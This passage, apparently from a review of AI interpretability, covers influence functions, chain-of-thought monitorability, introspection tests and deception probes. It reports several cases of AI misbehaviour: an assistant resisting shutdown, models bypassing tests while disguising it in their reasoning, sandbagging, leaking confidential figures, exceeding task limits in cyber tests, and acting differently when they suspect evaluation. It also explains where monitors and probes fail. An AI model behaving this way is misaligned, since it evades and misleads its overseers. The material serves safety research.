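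People can also wrongly credit a supplied document for an answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that an answer can agree with the document and still come entirely from the model's memory. Their method looks for signs inside a model that a document was in its pre-training data, but it can't confirm which source produced a particular answer.

### Estimating the effect of a training document

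When an answer does come from memory, researchers can look next at the training data. The most direct way to measure a document's effect would be to retrain the model without it and compare the outputs. But that takes a whole training run for each document, and a modern model may have learned from billions of documents.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. They answer the question of how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Let *f* be a measure of the output, such as the score of a particular answer, and let *L*(*z*) be the model's error on a training example *z*. If *z* gets a small extra weight ε, then

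change in *f* ≈ −ε × ∇*f* · **H**⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*f* and ∇*L*(*z*) describe how the output and the error on example *z* change as each of the model's weights changes. The Hessian matrix **H** describes how the total training error curves as the weights change, and so how much changing them would raise the error on the rest of the data. An example has a large influence if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that affects the output but raises the error on the other data only a little.

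Suppose a model with a single weight has to predict one number and learns from 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising the squared error. It settles on the average, 3. According to the formula, adding a second 6 will raise the prediction by (6 − 3) / 4 = 0.75, but retraining raises it by only 0.6, to 3.6. The approximation works well when each example is a small part of the data. If the model had learned from 1,000 numbers averaging 3, the estimate and the true change would both be about 0.003.

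Large models cause two further problems. The first is the amount of computation required. For a model with 52 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the method also needs ∇*L*(*z*) for every document it considers. The second is that the classical formula assumes the error has reached its minimum, but developers stop training before it does. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reduced the computation by approximating the Hessian one layer at a time, considering only the weights of the neurons and searching a fraction of the pre-training text. They also limited their question to what would happen if the finished model learned a little from *z* while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They expect this to miss large reorganisations during training.

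Grosse and colleagues' best-known example is a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages mostly shared short strings with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing", and had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers conclude that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

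This is useful evidence, since a reader of the conversation alone could easily take it for a plan to survive. But it isn't proof, because the assistant was trained further after pre-training, and the influence estimates covered only pre-trained models. Oddly, the estimates also drop almost to zero when a training passage has its key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and answer.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

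It's hard to tell whether the passages at the top of such a list mattered. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by removing every sentence they could find with a certain property and training a second model on the rest. One property was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). Their largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86 per cent of test pairs when trained on all the text, but in only 54 per cent when trained without the relevant sentences. Guessing would give 50 per cent. So the model had learned the pattern mainly from those sentences, and a good attribution method should find them.

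The methods found some patterns much better than others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential training sentences had the right property. The highest share was 51 per cent for the "anymore" group and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100 per cent on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most other tests.

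Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", even though it has no reflexive pronoun. This makes the low percentages weaker evidence of failure, but it also means that people who want every example of a pattern can't rely on the top of the list.

Facts were harder to trace to training sentences. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35 per cent of the top sentences mentioned both Paris and France. With one method on a Wikipedia-trained model, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two. The method may have missed the right sentences, or the model may have learned from sentences about Paris alone. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the model often still got a fact right after the sentences for it were removed. The models were small, and Sindlinger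 and colleagues trained each only once, although influence estimates can vary between training runs.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for large language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers reweighted or removed the training data. Influence functions are therefore better for suggesting which kinds of text shaped a behaviour than for deciding whom to pay or blame for it.

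### Searching the training data for exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a search tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It does not estimate how much the training data influenced the answer. The Allen Institute for AI offers it with its open OLMo models, including one trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

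The search is fast because the developers index the training data in advance. They take the text that starts at each position and sort these texts alphabetically. The program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest matching phrase that starts there, then drops any phrase contained in a longer one. It keeps the phrases made up of the least common tokens, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents with BM25. In tests on 98 conversations, the main steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

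The documents it shows are often only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the first document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. Liu and colleagues had compared GPT-4o's ratings for an earlier version with a human expert's, and the two mostly agreed.

OLMoTrace is good at showing whether a model's wording already existed in its training data. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", users could open a matching document and judge how reliable its source was. But Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the answer or supports it. In another case, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the step calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared verbatim in its post-training data. Anyone solving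 such a problem might write the same line, so the match doesn't show that OLMo copied the solution.

A missing match also proves little, because a small change of wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens but much worse on those longer than 15, where the new names broke up the matching text. The tool also needs the complete training data, which many developers keep private, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

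## Reading the model's written reasoning and self-reports

Attribution methods connect an answer to the prompt or the training data, but they leave out the steps in between. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to learn about those steps because it takes no special tools. Users can also ask a model what it was thinking. Both sources are in plain language, which makes it easy to trust them too much.

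### Why written steps carry information

A transformer can do only a limited amount of work for each token, because its vectors pass through the layers once and a result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one. But once the model writes the result down, it becomes part of the text, and all the layers can use it for later tokens. To multiply 347 by 28, a model can write that 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then add them to get 9,716. Without the written steps, it would have to do most of this before writing the first digit.

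If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model therefore has to write some of them down, where people can read them. It doesn't have to do this for easier problems. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing "Texas" anywhere. Which problems are easy depends on the model, so a more capable one may need to write less.

A model also doesn't have to write down everything that influenced it. Reinforcement learning can reward a chain of thought that leads to a good answer even if it leaves some of those influences out. A chain of thought can also present a sensible method that the model didn't use, just as Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 gave the schoolbook method.

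*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers can't easily observe the reasoning a model actually used, so they usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by looking for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model says that river A is longer than river B, but says that B is longer when the question is reversed. If it gives a different argument for each answer, the arguments probably didn't decide the answers.

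Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. Paraphrasing checks whether the answer depended on the exact wording rather than the meaning. Results of such tests vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so it makes little sense to call a model faithful or unfaithful in general.

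These edits can show that a model uses its written steps, but not that the steps are complete. A model might follow every step it wrote and still leave out the reason it argued for that answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers use hint experiments to look for omissions of this kind. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and the model answers B. The researcher then asks it again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the remark probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If the chain of thought argues for C only from the facts of the question, it has probably left out an important influence on the answer. After many questions, the researcher can calculate how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint when the answer changed. Chen and colleagues (2025) used this design to test reasoning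 models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

Reasoning models do better on such tests than non-reasoning models, but they don't always acknowledge the hint. *Lie to Me* reports that earlier researchers found three of them (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. Those researchers used only one exam and only hints that tempt a model to agree with someone, so the result may not hold for other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also concludes that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

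A changed answer isn't proof that the hint worked. Models choose tokens partly at random, and this one might have answered C on a second attempt anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a correction for this. Let *p*₀ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer without the hint, and *p*₁ the share that give it with the hint. Then

smallest share of hinted answers that the hint caused = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

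Suppose the model answers C in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and 80 per cent with it. At least 60 of every 80 C answers given with the hint, or 75 per cent, must be due to the hint. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and classifies whether the hint was responsible. If it attributes 60 per cent of those C answers to the hint, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Scores above 1 count as 1.

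This avoids penalising the monitor for answers that the model would have given anyway. But a monitor that attributed every answer to the hint would get a perfect score, even if the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so a fair test also has to count false alarms.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful in every respect to help someone catch misbehaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning can be useful evidence even if it doesn't explain how the model got its answer. If a coding assistant writes that it will get around a failing test instead of fixing the program, its developer learns something important even if the rest of the reasoning is inaccurate. Conversely, research reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor.

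Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports results on monitorability tests from Guan and colleagues (2025). In each test, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a grader supplies the correct answer.

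Some of the tests are hint experiments, in which the monitor must detect whether a change to the model's situation influenced its answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task that had no honest solution.

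OpenAI runs the tests with monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. It summarises the results with a score called g-mean². For a simple yes-or-no property, this is

g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

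In these tests, monitorability generally rises with the length of the reasoning, and monitors that can read the reasoning do much better than those that see only actions. OpenAI expects that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions without the reasoning, but the reasoning matters more when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. For example, if a model does badly on a test of its abilities, its answers alone won't show whether it was trying.

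Length alone doesn't determine how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies Guan and colleagues' tests to DiffusionGemma, a model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than the corresponding Gemma model on every test, which should have made it harder to monitor, but the two were about equally easy to monitor. The comparison is incomplete because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public dataset meant to catch misbehaviour.

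### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Averaged across the tests, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. Monitors that could see everything also did worse with Astra for most lengths.

Most of the gap comes from Astra writing less. With both models set to medium effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments. This is partly reassuring because it suggests that Astra's reasoning is still informative when there is enough of it. But users and companies get chains of the model's usual length, so the equal-length comparison understates the practical problem.

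The gap remained in two environments even when the reasoning was long. One involved health questions, with a patient's opinion as the planted influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent. Oddly, Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers there more often than Sol did, so a reader could have learned about the influence from the answers even though the reasoning left it out.

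Wording also made a difference. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a way around the rules as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly said that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording is necessarily deliberate concealment.

Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions. Some of this was a real improvement, as with the health questions, but in other cases it had little to do with openness. In one environment where both models secretly passed on confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less well. Some of the remaining differences came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, or rested on very few cases. Someone therefore needs to read the underlying examples before drawing conclusions from small differences in the scores.

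OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as an instruction to write it entirely in lowercase. A chain of thought is more trustworthy if the model can't shape it at will. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is again between chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent.

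The increase is large, but it doesn't directly measure a loss of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares the two properties across 12 models and finds that their relationship depends on the instruction and the monitoring test. A model that can write in lowercase on request may not be able to leave out specific information, and even if it can, it may not do so unless asked.

The most direct challenge to reading a model's reasoning is that Astra needs less of it. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could still do many more tasks than its predecessors. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra couldn't have moved the steps into another part of its output. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long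 they would take a person. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra without reasoning, but the result still weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its steps.

OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. That rise accompanied a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. One commentator, in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suspects that the loss of monitorability is related to recurrent depth, a new technique that OpenAI used. Recurrent depth generally means passing activations through some of the same layers more than once, which gives a model more steps before it has to write anything. That makes the suspicion reasonable,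 but confirming it or ruling it out would require comparing similar models with and without the technique.

*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises a test that Anthropic reported of whether models would continue an attempt to compromise research. In the runs where Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released in April 2026, actively continued, its reasoning didn't match its output in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures cover only runs in which the model was already misbehaving, so they don't show how often its everyday reasoning is misleading. They are still worrying, because a monitor most needs the reasoning to be accurate in those runs. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 is more capable of acting covertly, but that Anthropic doesn't think the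 increase is large enough to invalidate its arguments about risk.

Chains of thought can still reveal things that actions don't, including whether a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI had both Astra and Sol continue 54,218 real internal coding tasks in a simulation where another model imitated the computer's responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the simulation.

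OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but doesn't rule it out, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and Astra writes less than Sol.

Even when a model writes that it may be in a simulation, it is hard to determine how that suspicion affects its behaviour. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests and found that it often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. It sometimes then attacked targets outside the limits of its task. If it did so only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. The institute couldn't tell from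 the reasoning alone whether this was the case and is running further experiments.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Self-reports are harder to check than chains of thought. Models have learned from many texts in which people describe what they think and feel, so a model can describe its own inner states convincingly whether or not it has access to them. To check whether a report is accurate, a researcher has to find out independently what is in the activations.

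In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by adding a known concept to a model's activations. He made a direction for each of 50 random words by the usual subtraction of averages, using the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by the word. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added one of the directions while it was responding, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

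To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought, identify the concept correctly and give a coherent answer. It also had to report the detection before it used the word for the concept. Steering a model towards "ocean" can make it talk about the ocean, and it might then infer from those sentences that something had happened, as an outside reader could. A report that comes before any such sentence has to depend on something inside the model.

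The wording of the question also matters. If Lindsey had asked what the model was thinking about, it could have begun "I am thinking about" and then produced the injected word because the injection made that word more likely, without having noticed the injection first. To answer yes when asked whether it notices an injected thought, the model seems to need some representation of its state as unusual.

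Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. In this setting, a report of an injection is therefore strong evidence that there was one, but a "no" doesn't rule one out. If half of all trials included an injection and the model said no in every trial except its successes, 44 per cent of its "no" answers would come from trials with an injection.

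Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, which counts against a general tendency to say yes. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to mention the concept. Lindsey therefore invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Random directions had to be much stronger than concept directions before the model noticed them at all, and it then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

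The model usually failed to detect a weak injection. With a very strong one, the concept took over its answer or the text became garbled. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything while the concept was obviously affecting its words. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also ran an experiment without asking the model in advance to introspect. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model answered that it was an accident. But if he had also injected the "bread" direction into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model seems to use its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to say something. This result is in some ways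 more impressive than the 20 per cent figure, because it shows the model using the information for an ordinary purpose. It also shows that altering a model's activations can make its account of its intentions false.

These results don't show that users can rely on what a model says about itself. Opus 4.1 often added descriptions of how a thought felt, for example that it was overly intense, and the experiments can't confirm those details. Lindsey also concedes that he didn't directly demonstrate an internal representation of "having a thought". The mechanism could be little more than a check for activations that don't suit the context, combined with a steered model's usual tendency to mention the concept it is steered toward. The model's reports would then have a real but narrow connection to its internal state.

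Whether a model reports a thought also depends partly on what it has been trained to say. None of the base models he tested gave more correct reports than their false alarms would explain, and versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals sometimes had many more false alarms than the released versions. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall, but among the other models, general ability was not strongly linked to success.

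*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows up with nearly the same question, tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected thought, and includes a condition that forces the model to name a concept. It grades noticing a thought separately from naming the right one, which is useful because a model may correctly sense a disturbance and then invent its content. Lindsey suspected this when models injected with random directions named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no visible pattern.

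The warning about injected thoughts also seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the concept. Everyday users give no such warning, and explaining a decision, such as why a model deleted a file, is much more complicated than identifying a single injected word. For that reason, some researchers train separate models to describe activations instead of relying on the original model's own reports.

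## Probes that test for one concept

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one thing, such as whether the model is being dishonest. Unlike a self-report, its output doesn't depend on what the model has learned to say about itself. The classifier described earlier, which could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in six models, was a probe. Most probes are linear, meaning they score an activation by its dot product with one direction.

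### Building a linear probe

To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers collect passages in which a model is honest and passages in which it isn't. They run the model on each passage and record the activation at a chosen layer, often at the last token. They then look for a direction that separates the two groups of activations. The simplest choice is the difference between the two averages, as in the Paris example.

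Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (1, 0) for honest passages and (3, 2) for dishonest ones. The direction is (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2). The honest average scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2, and the dishonest average scores 10. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), scores 6, so 6 is a reasonable threshold. A new activation of (3, 1) scores 8, so the probe flags it as dishonest.

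This method ignores how much the examples vary around their averages. If the second number jumped around in both groups, it would deserve less weight than the first. Logistic regression learns the weights from the individual examples instead:

probability of dishonesty = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the direction and *b* is a constant that shifts the threshold. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If training produced *w* = (2, 2) and *b* = −6, then for the activation (3, 1), *w* · *h* + *b* would be 8 − 6 = 2, which gives a probability of 88 per cent.

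Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

A probe can get a high AUROC by learning a feature that often appears alongside the concept instead of the concept itself. If most of the dishonest passages contain the word "never", the probe may just detect that word. Wu and Wei (2026) reduced this risk in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* by building six datasets from minimal pairs, two texts that are identical except for the part that decides the label. In one pair, a user asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless version replaces those words with "stage money".

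Wu and Wei then trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. For probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the error with a million examples fell from 0.18 in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, to 0.056 in the largest, which has 72 billion. Larger models also needed far fewer examples. To get halfway from guessing to its best result, a probe needed about 8,200 examples on the smallest model and 240 on the largest. An approximate formula for this family is

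error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

where *D* is the number of examples, *N* is the model's size in billions of weights, and the floor is 0.15 × *N*^−0.22. With 10,000 examples and a 7-billion-weight model, the error comes to about 0.14. When Wu and Wei fitted such formulas to a family's smaller models, they predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. A developer could therefore estimate how many examples to collect before building the probe. But the test examples came from the same six datasets as the training examples, so the formulas don't predict how well a probe will handle new kinds of text.

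### Deception probes on unfamiliar text

A simple probe can sometimes detect behaviour that was absent from its training examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried to detect when the model that writes vulnerable code in 2024 was about to misbehave. According to Barez and colleagues, they took prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average activations when the answer was "no" from the average when it was "yes". The resulting direction had an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this worked because the model's normal and misbehaving states were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Researchers had trained this behaviour into the model, and deception that arises in other ways may be harder to separate.

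Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to detect deception more generally. They gave a model the same factual statement after telling it to be honest and after telling it to be deceptive, and trained a probe to identify which instruction it had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that this probe scored above 0.96 on tests involving hidden insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It also sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

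Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so a statement might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore had to learn from the effect of the instruction. They then tested it on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies, and its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

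The probe scored lowest on a dataset that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and had to say whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. It answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe flags honest answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

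The researchers also wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and overt lying. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they chose each probe after seeing how it did, which inflates that figure. On new data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases.

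Probes trained on examples from each dataset did much better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore separate the replies, although it may partly rely on quirks of the dataset. It is harder to find training examples that resemble the deception a developer will face.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that deception probes work better on new data when the honest and deceptive examples differ in the same way as in training. Three of the five probes tested were perfect on data like their training data, but the best scored only 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Four of the five still scored above 0.95 on one of these datasets, where, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. The best probe reached 0.706 on the other, a set of role-playing scenarios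 in which the answers themselves were deceptive. Apollo's probe had scored 0.964 on role-playing with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so the model's size may explain part of the gap.

Training probes on more varied data can make them more reliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes became unreliable when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data. This suggests that narrow training data caused the failures, and that linear probes can work across such changes. But it is probably easier to prepare a probe for a new style than for a new kind of lie.

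### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

A probe with a very high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. The researchers replayed records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the records with falsification. When the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

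Suppose a company checks 100,000 one-turn tasks, 100 of which involve falsification, and the same rates hold. At the looser threshold, the probe catches about 57 of the 100 and also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 innocent tasks. Fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms are correct. The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is how common the behaviour is, *c* is the share of cases caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The stricter threshold halves the false alarms to 999 but catches only 19 cases, so the share of correct alarms falls to about 1.9 per cent.

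The probabilities from a logistic probe have the same problem. If half of the probe's training examples were dishonest but only one in 1,000 real answers is, the 88 per cent it gives for the activation (3, 1) should be about 0.7 per cent. A flag from a probe is therefore usually a reason to look more closely rather than to act.

### Probes as cheap monitors

Probes are attractive for monitoring because they read activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

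A system at Anthropic looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal. Because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, the final score combines both results, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

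For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 5 for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the extra computation at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 traffic. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also deploying probes to flag potential misuse as Claude writes its responses.

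A probe that checks a response while the model is still writing it is harder to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmless opening is labeled "harmful" if the conversation later turns dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues made the training concentrate on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm.

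*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem with Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. An ordinary linear probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and the other 99,900 tokens of computer code score 0, the average is only 0.01. In the paper's tests, this kind of probe missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in long prompts.

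Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem but can cause false alarms, because a longer text has more places where a high score can occur by chance. A linear probe that took the peak of a running average missed under 2 per cent of these attacks but flagged almost 14 per cent of harmless long prompts. DeepMind selected a more complex probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts.

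Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than either. They also tried using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination used Flash only 8 per cent of the time and made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put misuse probes into its Gemini products.

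Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Its testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but they were attacking the combined system, so this doesn't show how strong the probe is by itself. DeepMind's selected probe missed 42 per cent of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. These attacks were also difficult for Flash, a more expensive monitor, which missed 21 per cent of them.

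### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

As with the Paris direction, later layers may not use the information a probe finds. It could be left over from an earlier step. A complex enough probe may even work out the answer itself. If an activation represents the numbers 347 and 28, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them, even if the model never does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much of a result comes from the probe's own ability to learn. Suppose a probe identifies words' parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity:

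selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the probe gets 90 per cent on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and the original 95 per cent is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. If it gets 60 per cent, the evidence is much stronger. Partly for this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works.

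High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they remove the probe's direction from the model's activations. Every activation then scores zero on that probe, so it can no longer separate honest passages from dishonest ones. Another direction may still separate them, so researchers can train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat. They then check whether the model's behaviour has changed. If it has, the model probably used some of what they removed, although the procedure can also damage other concepts.

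Activation patching tests whether the information is enough to change the behaviour. Researchers take the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction and use it to replace the matching part in a run on a different input. In the example with the direction (2, 2), patching from (3, 1) into the honest activation (1, 0) gives (2.5, 1.5), which scores 8, the same as (3, 1). If the model then lies, the direction can cause dishonesty.

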